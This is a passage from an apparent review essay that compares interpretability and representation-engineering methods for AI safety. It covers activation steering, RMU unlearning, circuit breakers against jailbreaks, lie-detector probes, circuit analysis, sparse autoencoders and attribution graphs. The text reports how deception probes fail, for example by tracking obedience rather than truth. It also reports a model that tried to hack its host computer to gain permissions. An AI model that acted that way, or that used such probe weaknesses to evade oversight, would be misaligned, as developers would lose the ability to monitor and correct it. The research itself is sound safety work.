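The difference of means is also the basis of contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They made two copies of each multiple-choice question about a behaviour, one ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other in the letter of the opposite answer, so the copies differ by a single token. They averaged the differences in activation over many questions and added the result to the model's activations at every token after the user's prompt.

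"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (willingness to let developers change the model). For each behaviour, it measured the average probability the model gave to the answer showing that behaviour on 50 test questions. For four of the seven behaviours in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, adding a steering vector for the behaviour to the model's activations increased it more than a system prompt asking for it did. For five, combining the vector with the prompt increased the behaviour more than the prompt alone.

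Steering looks clearly better than prompting in these numbers, but a developer would want to reduce five of the seven behaviours. For those five, the useful comparison is between subtracting the vector and writing a prompt against the behaviour.

| Behaviour to reduce | No intervention | Prompt against it | Vector subtracted | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
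| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Steering did better on three behaviours and prompting on two, and the gap was never more than 0.05. With 50 questions per behaviour, this is close to a tie. Panickssery and colleagues say a more thorough search might have found better prompts. They also chose their steering layers by looking at the effect on the test questions, so those questions were not fully held out.

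Fine-tuning was a stronger but erratic competitor to steering. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on the same multiple-choice data, then had GPT-4 rate its free-form replies on a ten-point scale. Fine-tuning against survival instinct cut the model's score from 4.75 to 0, while steering only lowered it to 4.28. But fine-tuning against hallucination raised the score from 3.28 to 3.96, while steering lowered it to 2.60. They did not tune the settings for fine-tuning, so a more careful attempt might have avoided this increase. Still, the results are decent evidence that steering sometimes carries over from multiple-choice questions to free-form replies where simple fine-tuning fails.

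Steering also changed behaviour in the wrong direction in some of the same experiments. Adding the sycophancy vector to the 13-billion-parameter model lowered sycophancy from 0.63 to 0.60, so adding and subtracting both reduced it. In the smaller model's free-form replies, subtracting the vector for coordination with other AIs raised that behaviour from 0.26 to 0.58. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to refuse more, adding the refusal vector reduced refusal from 5.34 to 4.42. These figures are all averages, which can also hide individual prompts on which steering had the opposite of its intended effect.

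*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies one cause of such uneven results. Contrastive activation addition adds the same amount regardless of how much of a behaviour is already present, so its effect varies between prompts. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation lies more than 2.5 units along a refusal direction, and three prompts start at 0, 1 and 4. Adding 2 units moves them to 2, 3 and 6. Only the second changes from compliance to refusal, because the first stays below the threshold and the third was already above it. A developer could instead measure each activation and move it to the same chosen position. This removes that source of variation, but it does not help when the direction represents the wrong thing.

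Steering can also damage a model's general abilities. Panickssery and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter model on MMLU questions with two options each, where guessing would give the correct answer an average probability of 0.50. The model assigned it 0.63 without steering and 0.57 after they subtracted the hallucination vector. They describe the effect on MMLU as not significant, but the drop of 0.06 is almost half of the model's original 0.13 advantage over guessing. Larger multiples of the vectors also made the model's writing worse, which limits how strongly it can be steered.

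Zou and colleagues preserved performance better when they trained the change into the model's weights. They used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games where players can pursue their goals by harmful means, and trained Llama 2 models away from immorality and power-seeking. Over 30 games, the 7-billion-parameter model's immorality score fell from 100.2 to 93.5 and its power score from 106.2 to 100.0, while its reward in the games hardly changed (19.5 before and 19.4 after). These are modest reductions of 6 or 7%. They reported a comparison only with untreated models, not with a model prompted to behave ethically, so the results don't show whether this training works better than a prompt.

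Bartoszcze and colleagues list lost performance, extra computing time and unreliable steering among the risks of representation engineering. They add that if concepts are not cleanly linear, there may be no settings that work across many problems. Researchers already have to search for the right layer and strength each time. Contrastive activation addition worked best at or near the 13th layer in the smaller Llama 2 model, and usually at the 14th or 15th in the larger one.

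### Removing hazardous knowledge

Training also lets researchers change how a model processes some text but not other text, which a fixed vector cannot do. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used this to make models forget knowledge that could help someone build weapons. They first spent over $200,000 creating a test of 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge close to dangerous information but safe enough to publish.

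Their unlearning method starts with an ordinary concept direction. They ran the prompts "You are a novice at…" and "You are an expert at…" with a hazardous topic filled in, and subtracted the expert activation from the novice one. Then they fine-tuned the model to minimise

‖a′(h) − (a(h) + c·v)‖² + α‖a′(r) − a(r)‖²

Here a is an activation in the original model, and a′ is the matching activation in the model being trained. The text h comes from hazardous documents and r from ordinary ones, v is the novice direction, and c and α are weights. The left-hand term pushes activations on hazardous text towards the novice end, and the right-hand term keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. If a hazardous passage originally produced the activation (3, 2) and c·v were (−2, 1), training would pull that activation towards (1, 3).

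In Zephyr-7B, an open model, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions, where guessing gives 25% on both. Accuracy on MMLU, which measures general ability, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Of the three existing unlearning methods Li and colleagues tried, the most effective on biology left accuracy there at 45.2% and lowered MMLU accuracy more, to 53.7%. Results were similar in the larger Yi-34B, though its MMLU accuracy fell further, from 72.9% to 69.0%.

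Li and colleagues also checked whether the altered model still had the knowledge but had stopped giving the answers. A linear probe trained on the model's activations did only slightly better than chance at recovering the answers. The altered models did about as badly on 122 biology questions that the researchers had judged too sensitive to publish as on the published ones. An automated attack also failed to recover the answers, but the researchers tried it on only one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt.

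The method removed too much, sharply reducing accuracy on introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need. Li and colleagues attribute this to the text they used to represent ordinary knowledge. It came from Wikipedia articles on many subjects, so the training had too little information about which parts of virology to keep. They suggest that a company could offer the altered model to the public and the original to approved researchers.

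This is probably the strongest early result for the top-down approach, since the method beat other unlearning methods by a wide margin and passed several further checks. It meets step two among unlearning methods, but Li and colleagues did not compare it with a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests. A company could use such a filter instead, and it would leave the model's knowledge of virology intact.

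The version that other researchers took up is called RMU, for representation misdirection for unlearning. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as pushing activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random direction. That direction does not represent novices or anything else, so all of the information about what to forget comes from the choice of documents. RMU counts as representation engineering because it works directly on activations without tracing how the model computes them, but its success is little evidence about whether models store hazardous knowledge along a single direction.

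Researchers still commonly compare new methods with RMU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that its new method, UUE, results in lower accuracy than RMU on the biology and cybersecurity questions, with slightly higher MMLU scores. Its two test models are Zephyr-7B, which Li and colleagues also used in 2024, and the even smaller Phi-1.5B. Reusing Zephyr-7B makes results easy to compare over time, but tests on such small models don't show how well either method would work on the most capable current systems, which know far more and have more ways to reconstruct lost knowledge.

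### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues extended the idea from hazardous knowledge to harmful replies in general. Their method, "circuit breakers", is named after the electrical safety device and involves no circuit analysis. They write that earlier attempts to eliminate harmful circuits from the bottom up had proved insufficient.

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for prompts that get around the refusal. Adversarial training adds examples of known attacks, but new ones often still work. Zou and colleagues tried to avoid having to anticipate each attack by targeting the model's reply. Whatever prompt an attacker uses, the model still has to produce the harmful text, and the researchers assumed that its activations while doing so would be similar each time.

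"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" describes fine-tuning a model on harmful replies and ordinary conversations. The training pushed the model's activations on the harmful replies to be at right angles to the original ones. For example, if a harmful reply originally produced the activation (3, 2), then (2, −3) would meet this goal because the dot product of the two is zero. A second training term kept activations on ordinary conversations close to their original values so that the model would continue to handle them normally. When the altered model starts to write something harmful, the later layers soon can't process its activations properly, and the reply becomes incoherent.

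The main experiment measured how often two open models complied with harmful requests, with no attack and under nine kinds of attack. A comparison with adversarial training was available for only one of the models.

| Model | Training | Average compliance with harmful requests | Conversation score (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Refusal training | 76.7% | 7.60 |
| Mistral-7B | Adversarial training | 31.7% | 6.00 |
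| Mistral-7B | Circuit breakers | 9.8% | 7.53 |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusal training | 38.1% | 8.05 |
| Llama-3-8B | Circuit breakers | 3.8% | 8.00 |

Circuit breakers cut compliance with harmful requests to about an eighth of its former level in Mistral and a tenth in Llama, with little loss of conversational ability. Adversarial training did better against two of the nine attacks, including the one used in its training. Cygnet, a Llama-based model that combines circuit breakers with other methods of representation control, had an average compliance rate of 0.8%.

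Zou and colleagues had chosen their settings using only simpler attacks, so testing against new attacks was a reasonable approximation of step three. But they ran the test themselves, and people who want to defeat a defence will adapt to it. Schwinn (2024) concluded in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the robustness claims may have been overestimated. The result therefore reaches step two when compared with other ways of training the model, but whether it reaches step three is disputed. As with unlearning, the main comparison does not include a separate filter. Zou and colleagues argue that filters are cumbersome, use a lot of resources and can also be evaded.

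Circuit breakers also differ mathematically from steering. Zou and colleagues say that a random target direction is "neither necessary nor optimal", and the right-angle target doesn't correspond to a concept either. Researchers still choose the concept, harm, when they assemble the examples, but they never extract a direction for it. So the two top-down methods with the largest reported effects, RMU and circuit breakers, both change a model's weights and need no interpretable direction. Hendrycks and Zou, who worked on both papers, can fairly count them as successes of working on activations. The two methods are much weaker evidence that safety researchers can find a concept in a model and strengthen or weaken it.

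### Harder tests for lie detectors

Detectors depend more directly on that idea, because a probe for deception is useful only if its direction tracks deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published linear probes for truth, lies or deception. These included the 2025 deception probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which are meant to detect deceptive behaviour in general as well as false statements.

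Three models, with between 27 and 70 billion parameters, played 15 characters who hold false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *1984*. Each model answered the same factual questions in character and as a normal assistant, producing 8,916 replies in total. For example, when asked whether a film crew staged the 1969 moon landing, a model playing a conspiracy theorist answers that the government filmed it in Hollywood, while the same model as an assistant answers that the landing was real.

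A probe could get a perfect score on these replies by recognising the instruction, without detecting anything about truth, because every false reply follows an instruction to play a character and every true one follows the standard instruction. Some earlier probes learned from data with the same weakness. Zou and colleagues' honesty direction also has this problem, since they obtained the direction by telling a model to be honest or dishonest. Von Klinski and colleagues removed the clue by placing both the true and the false reply after the character's instruction, and many of the probes then failed to tell true replies from false ones.

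They built three more tests to find out what the probes had been detecting instead. Each test reversed the usual correlation between truth and another property.

- Likelihood. Assistants usually say true things, so true statements are usually also more probable ones. The researchers gave a model a series of examples in which a scoring rule rewarded false answers, until a false answer became the more probable continuation.
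- The character's beliefs. They described a person who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to express that belief. A probe that follows the character will score the false statement as true.
- Compliance. They asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. A probe that has learned to detect obedience will prefer the wrong answer.

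Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. The results show what some of the probes had learned, not just that they make mistakes on unfamiliar data. A probe that detects obedience instead of lying could score well when lying and disobedience occur together, but it would miss a model that lies because someone told it to.

One objection to the experiments with characters is that most people would not call a model's replies lies if a user had asked it to play a flat-earther, so a probe that doesn't flag them is arguably correct. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. They concede that role-play is not a clear case of deception, but argue that a false statement can do the same harm whatever the model's reason for making it. Someone who rejects their definition can discount the results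 about characters, but the compliance test doesn't depend on it, because a probe that rates 11 above 13 due to the brackets is not measuring truth under any definition.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a linear probe on elementary facts, and included answers that conflict with an instruction so that the probe would not learn to detect obedience instead of truth. It separated true from false replies better than any of the eight and passed all three tests. So the problem lay at least partly in the examples that earlier researchers had used, and a linear probe can do much better than theirs did. This is good news for the top-down approach. But the same researchers wrote the tests and designed the probe, so they knew which confusions to train against. The probe could still be affected by a fourth confusion that nobody has thought of.

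There is also evidence only that their new probe can recognise falsehoods about matters like the shape of the Earth. A developer doesn't need access to activations to catch those, since a second language model could read the reply and spot the error. To be usable for safety, a probe would have to catch lies that an outside reader cannot check, such as lies about what a model intends to do or whether it deliberately did badly on a test. Good data for that is difficult to collect because researchers need some way of knowing when the model is lying.

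Long conversations may also cause problems for probes. Von Klinski and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lampinen and colleagues, which found that a model's representation of truth can change greatly during a conversation. They also cite Kretschmar and colleagues, who tested Goldowsky-Dill's probes on new cases and found that the probes can fail to generalise. The eight older probes therefore fall short of step three, whatever they achieved on their original data. The new probe has passed harder tests, but mostly on single-sentence answers to yes-or-no questions.

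## Experiments with neurons, circuits and sparse autoencoders

Every probe in those tests learned from examples that a researcher had chosen. Bottom-up researchers start with the network's own parts, at first single neurons. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2015 and 2016, researchers examined by hand the neurons of recurrent networks, an older type of language model. They found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line, although nobody had trained the networks to do so. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so later researchers looked for groups of components that work together.

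### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

The best-known circuit in a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the indirect object, "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, investigated how GPT-2 small does this. OpenAI released this model in 2019, and it has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues chose the task partly because a simple procedure solves it: list the names so far, cross out any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

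They generated sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by dividing the probability it gave the right name by the probability it gave the other name, then taking the natural logarithm. The score averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's output. They ran the model on the sentence about Mary and on a copy with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". The copy has the same grammar but no repeated name, so nothing in it marks one name as the right answer. Then they used a technique called path patching. One head at a time, they replaced the head's activation on the first sentence with its activation on the second, but only along the direct route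 to the output, so all the other heads still received the original activation. Ordinary activation patching would also have picked out heads that matter only because later heads rely on them.

Three heads near the end of the model, which Wang and colleagues called name movers, caused a large drop in the score. An attention head divides a total attention of 1 among the tokens so far, and these heads gave 0.59 of it to Mary on average. They also copy the name they attend to. When the researchers simulated one of these heads attending fully to one name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

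They then repeated the procedure to find out why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John. This time they patched each head's contribution only where it fed into the name movers, and found four heads that direct attention away from John. In another round, they found heads that detect the repeated name. Some of these are induction heads, which usually continue a repeated sequence but here pass on the position of the first "John".

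| Group of heads | Number | Role in the sentence about Mary and John |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads | 9 | Detect that John has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) | 4 | Direct attention away from John |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to Mary and make her name more probable |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over if the name movers are missing |
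| Negative name movers | 2 | Make the name they attend to less probable |

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. Wang and colleagues describe it as 1.1% of the model because they count each head separately at every token position.

To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the three-name sentences. The score fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit accounts for 87% of the behaviour on this measure. The odds in favour of the right name fell from about 35:1 to about 22:1.

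The 87% figure for the 26-head circuit is less informative than it looks. Wang and colleagues also tested a circuit of about half the size, without the backup and negative heads, and it came within 0.1 of the full model's score, while the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. Yet the smaller circuit is the worse explanation, because it leaves out how the model compensates when heads are removed. Removing all three name movers from GPT-2 small lowers the score by only 5%, since the backup heads take over.

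The researchers therefore added a harder test. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The circuit still matched the model when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some for which the two scores differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect. The 26-head circuit did about as badly in this search as the smaller circuit. The analysis also left out the MLP blocks, and removing all the blocks after the first layer left the model unable to do the task.

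Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict when the model would fail. The circuit works by detecting the repeated name, so they expected that repeating Mary's name as well would disrupt it. When they added the sentence "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they repeated John's name instead, the rate was 0.4%. Many interpretability papers never attempt to predict behaviour, and this prediction succeeded. But the researchers concede that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit, and they did not compare it with a person trying out variations. The prediction would also inform only a small decision, such as whether to trust GPT-2 small to keep track of who receives what. The result is at step one of the four-step scale.

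### The same techniques on Chinchilla

GPT-2 small has 117 million parameters, so there was reason to doubt that circuit analysis would work on models large enough to pose serious risks. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested it on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model about 600 times as large. They studied how Chinchilla produces the letter of the correct answer to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, but not how it works out which answer is correct.

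Of the model's 5,200 attention heads and MLP blocks, 45 accounted for 80% of the direct push towards the correct letter. When the researchers transplanted the outputs of all 45 from one question into another, the model mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question. The most interesting heads attend to the label beside the right answer and copy it to the output. So the techniques from small models could locate the relevant parts of a very large one. However, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects overall, and the researchers could not say why.

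Lieberum and colleagues had more trouble explaining what information these heads use. An attention head compares a list of numbers at the current token, called the query, with another list at each earlier token, called the key, and attends where the two match. They found that they could compress the queries and keys to three numbers each without harming performance. That isn't very surprising, since the model had to distinguish four labels, and any four points fit into three dimensions. The interesting possibility was that the three numbers represented something general, such as "second item in a list".

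To test this, they changed the format of the questions. Replacing the line breaks with semicolons or full stops, or removing the introductory sentence, made no real difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss (the model's prediction error). With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, so there was little to explain. The three numbers seem to represent partly the position in a list and partly the particular letters A to D.

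In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the work of Lieberum and colleagues as an intensive, months-long effort whose results weakened when the format changed "just slightly". Lieberum and colleagues call such work labour intensive but do not say how many months it took. The essay's description of the format change is fair for the letters but wrong for the punctuation. Lieberum and colleagues also say that their explanation is partial, which is the critics' main conclusion.

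Developers use multiple-choice tests to check models for dangerous knowledge, so how a model chooses letters could matter for safety. On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla chose the correct letter 26% of the time, barely better than guessing. When Lieberum and colleagues scored it by the probability of each answer's text, it got 32%. A developer who looked only at the letters would underestimate what this model knows. This useful finding comes from scoring the same test in two ways, which requires no circuit analysis. The circuit explains how the larger model produces the letter, but it is hard to see which decision that would change.

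### Sparse autoencoders on a production model

Both circuit studies required a lot of manual work, and both used whole attention heads as parts. A review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), lists scalability and automation among the field's challenges. SAEs offered help with both, because training finds the features without human labels. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was offering to customers at the time.

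The largest autoencoder had a dictionary of 34 million features. On a typical token, fewer than 300 were active, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. Someone who looks only at the features will miss anything the model represents in the remaining variance. About 65% of the 34 million features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million that did. Amodei's figure of more than 30 million features for this model appears to include the inactive ones.

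One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all the text that activates it most strongly mentions the bridge, and pictures of the bridge activate it too, although Templeton and colleagues trained the SAE only on text. When they turned the feature up to ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, so the feature affects the model's output as well as responding to its input. They chose this feature and three others for close study because the meanings were easy to state.

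Templeton and colleagues also found features related to deception, power-seeking and biological weapons. A developer might use the deception features to judge whether a reply is honest. The researchers warn against reading much into any of these features, because a model can know about lies without telling any. For example, a deception feature might become active when the model summarises a spy novel. To show that a feature is useful, someone would need to test whether it identifies deceptive replies better than a linear probe or a second model that reads the text. The researchers instead compared how easy features and neurons were to interpret. That comparison matters for the science, but a developer isn't choosing between features and neurons, so as a safety result this work is still at an early stage.

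The features were also less tidy than they first seemed. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* recounts that different teams decomposed the same model and got different features, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to the label. The blog also describes an experiment by Anthropic on Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model from 2026. In some tests, Mythos had tried to hack the computer it was running on to gain extra permissions, and features for security risks and unsafe code were active at the time. Blocking those features made the model more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise that an action was risky and hold back.

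The labels on those features were accurate, as far as anyone knows, but the researchers had no account of how later parts of the model used the features. A concept direction for security risk could mislead a developer in the same way, so this failure is an argument for tracing connections.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs are an attempt to trace those connections. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in 2025, introduces the method and demonstrates it on an 18-layer language model.

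In the standard example, a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph shows two steps rather than a memorised association of "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these, combined with the request for a capital, make Austin more probable. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered Sacramento. *ADAG* (2026) notes that researchers have found very similar circuits in two models, Claude Haiku and Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B.

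A person still had to read those graphs and decide which nodes belonged together. *ADAG* automates this by grouping nodes according to what drives them and what they affect, then having a language model describe each group. The researchers tested the full process on a dataset of questions about capitals, where they already knew roughly what they should find.

Anthropic's researchers estimated in 2025 that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. The examples they published come from that quarter. The estimate is unusually candid, but it depends on the researchers' own judgement of what is satisfying, and a graph can look convincing and still be wrong. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) claims only that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output. The released tools let outsiders make graphs for popular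 open models and check such claims themselves.

A developer could use the method to decide whether to believe a model's account of its own reasoning. Anthropic's researchers say that it can sometimes expose worrying steps the reply omits. One clear graph might be enough to show that a model reached an answer dishonestly. If an investigator tries ten variations of a suspicious prompt, and each has an independent one-in-four chance of yielding a useful graph, the chance of getting at least one is about 94%. The real chance is probably lower, because similar prompts are likely to fail for similar reasons.

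Showing that a model is not deceptive is much harder. If three quarters of the graphs are uninformative, finding no deceptive step in the rest is weak evidence. The Dallas example also doesn't test the graphs' value for safety, since nobody needed a graph to find out what the model would answer. An investigation that uses graphs should be compared with questioning the model, reading its written reasoning and varying the prompt. The two-step circuit is a good scientific result, but attribution graphs are also at step one until someone shows that investigators catch more with them than without them.

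### Training models to have small circuits

All the work described so far analysed models that developers had trained for other purposes. Leo Gao's team at OpenAI instead tried to train a model that would be easier to analyse. During training, they forced most of its weights to zero, so that each part connected to only a few others. They then pruned everything the model did not need for a particular task.

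*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that the remaining circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text about equally well. In the reverse test, the team removed only the circuit, and performance on the task fell sharply. Backup heads make this kind of test difficult in GPT-2 small, which can still perform its task after losing all three name movers.

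This research could inform developers' choice of what kind of model to build. If a network with readable circuits had the same abilities as other models, developers would have a strong reason to prefer it. But the comparison holds only prediction quality constant, and a developer would also need to know the cost of training. The circuits also concern simple behaviours, so they provide little evidence about whether circuits for deception or power-seeking would be equally compact.

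Sparse training may still help researchers understand existing models. Gao's team also trained sparse models together with "bridges", linear maps that translate between the activations of the sparse model and those of an ordinary one. A researcher could then study a more readable counterpart of a model already in use. This would help with safety only if the counterpart shared the original's rare faults, and matching the original's typical performance does not guarantee that.

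*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. The ordinary models compared included Pythia-70m, which is smaller than GPT-2 small. The researchers hope to apply their methods to ordinary models once someone finds a better way to divide up the weights. So far, the work has helped explain models but has had no measured effect on any model's safety.

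### Scientific results and safety results

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, written by 29 researchers, including several from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They write that the field "still has considerable distance to cover" on most of its scientific and engineering goals. They also doubt that attention heads are the right units of analysis, since heads, like neurons, often do several unrelated jobs. This is a problem for the circuit in GPT-2 small, which describes what 26 heads do on one type of sentence and may not show what they do on other text.

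Barez and colleagues add that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss. They also warn that a partial or wrong explanation could create false confidence. Most of these reviewers work on interpretability, so they have reasons to ask for more research but little reason to understate what it has achieved, and their doubts deserve some weight.

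The gap exists partly because scientists can choose which behaviour to study. Wang and colleagues picked a task with a known solution, so they could recognise the right circuit. They could also generate as many examples as they wanted. A team that suspects a model of deception may have a single odd transcript and no idea what procedure the model followed.

Partial explanations are also more useful to a scientist than to a safety team. Other researchers can build on a circuit that accounts for 87% of a behaviour. But suppose someone had planted a fault in GPT-2 small that reversed its preference on one sentence in a thousand. The model's average score would fall by about 0.007, far less than the existing gap of 0.46 between the model's score and the circuit's. A serious fault could easily go unnoticed in the part of the behaviour that the circuit doesn't explain.

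Finally, an explanation can be valuable even if everyone already knows what the model will do. Prompting could not have revealed that GPT-2 small has backup heads, so it can't replace circuit analysis as science. But a safety team usually wants to know or change the model's behaviour, and for that purpose simpler methods such as prompting compete directly with circuit analysis. Circuit breakers, by contrast, greatly reduced compliance with harmful requests, at least in their developers' tests, but explained almost nothing about how the model works.

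The science is still relevant to safety. Sharkey and colleagues argue for reverse engineering partly because networks can solve problems in ways that people would not think of. Their example is a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 is 2. People would add the numbers and subtract 12. The network instead used a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves, and researchers understood it only in retrospect.

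A top-down researcher has to name a concept before looking for its direction, and nobody would have thought to name that one. If a model's most dangerous tendencies are equally unfamiliar, researchers who start from its parts might find them where a probe for "deception" would not. The name circuit and the Dallas graph don't test this, because researchers could guess both procedures in advance. A better test is to train a hidden objective into a model and ask investigators to find it without telling them what to look for.

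## Tests that set both approaches the same task

Researchers have run audits of that kind, but most direct comparisons use an easier task. Researchers name a concept in advance, apply several methods to the same model, and measure which method best detects the concept or steers the model towards it.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the usual benchmark for later steering papers. It covers two layers in each of two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. A typical concept is "terms related to apple trees". For each concept, the supervised methods learn from 144 example replies, half of which contain the concept.

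The benchmark's concepts are the labels of SAE features. Google DeepMind had already trained the SAEs on these models, and a language model had labelled their features. So every concept has a matching SAE feature, at least in principle, and the SAE needs none of the 144 examples.

In the steering test, the model gets an ordinary instruction, such as "Write a poem", and has to work the concept into its reply. A second language model then gives the reply 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

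3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any rating is zero, the score is zero, so a reply that repeats "apple" forty times might earn 2 for the concept but would score zero overall if it got 0 for fluency. The researchers choose each method's steering strength using five instructions, then score the method on five others.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
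|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations in several layers) | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |

Prompting tied with LoReFT in the smaller model and was far ahead in the larger one. LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model through small add-on weight matrices, scored 0.602 and 0.580 at the two layers of the larger model. The SAE's average of 0.165 is roughly what a method would get if one reply in nine scored 1.5 and the rest scored zero.

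Difference of means beat the SAE at all four layers, though by less than 0.03 at two of them. Linear artificial tomography, the method that Zou and colleagues introduced with representation engineering, averaged 0.127, below the SAE. Neither SAEs nor the original top-down methods did well at steering, and both scored far below methods that write a prompt or train on the desired replies.

The top-down side did better at detection, in which each method scores texts for the presence of a concept. The measure is the chance that a random text with the concept outscores a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Difference of means averaged about 0.94 and SAE features about 0.70. Linear artificial tomography scored about 0.71, again no better than the SAE.

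The average detection score for SAEs rose sharply, to about 0.92, when the researchers ignored feature labels and chose the feature that best separated the two sets of texts in the training examples. The SAEs often contained a usable feature, but it wasn't the one with the matching label. Choosing features this way barely changed the steering scores, which were 0.186 and 0.143 in the larger model. Li and colleagues had similarly found that the most accurate directions from truthfulness probes were poor for steering.

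### Better features and better-trained vectors

A feature's label describes the texts that activate it, but steering depends on what the feature does to later layers. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov tried to choose features by their effects. They amplified each feature once on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and checked whether the words associated with the feature became more probable. One feature responded strongly to the word "primary" but had almost no such effect, and amplifying it made the model write "school school school". A feature for hair had a large effect, and amplifying it by the right amount made the model write about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

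When Arad and colleagues kept only the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that passed a strict threshold, the steering score in Gemma-2-9B rose to 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. But their own rerun of the benchmark without filtering gave 0.293 and 0.387, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in *AxBench*. At layer 31, three quarters of the improvement therefore came from rerunning the test. They suggest that a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge could explain the difference between their rerun and *AxBench*.

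Filtering also changes the test, because it drops any concept whose feature fails the threshold, while the other methods' scores cover all 500 concepts. A developer who needs to steer a particular concept can't swap it for one with a better feature. The result shows that some SAE features steer fairly well and that a check needing little compute can find them, but it doesn't show that SAEs beat the other methods on the same concepts.

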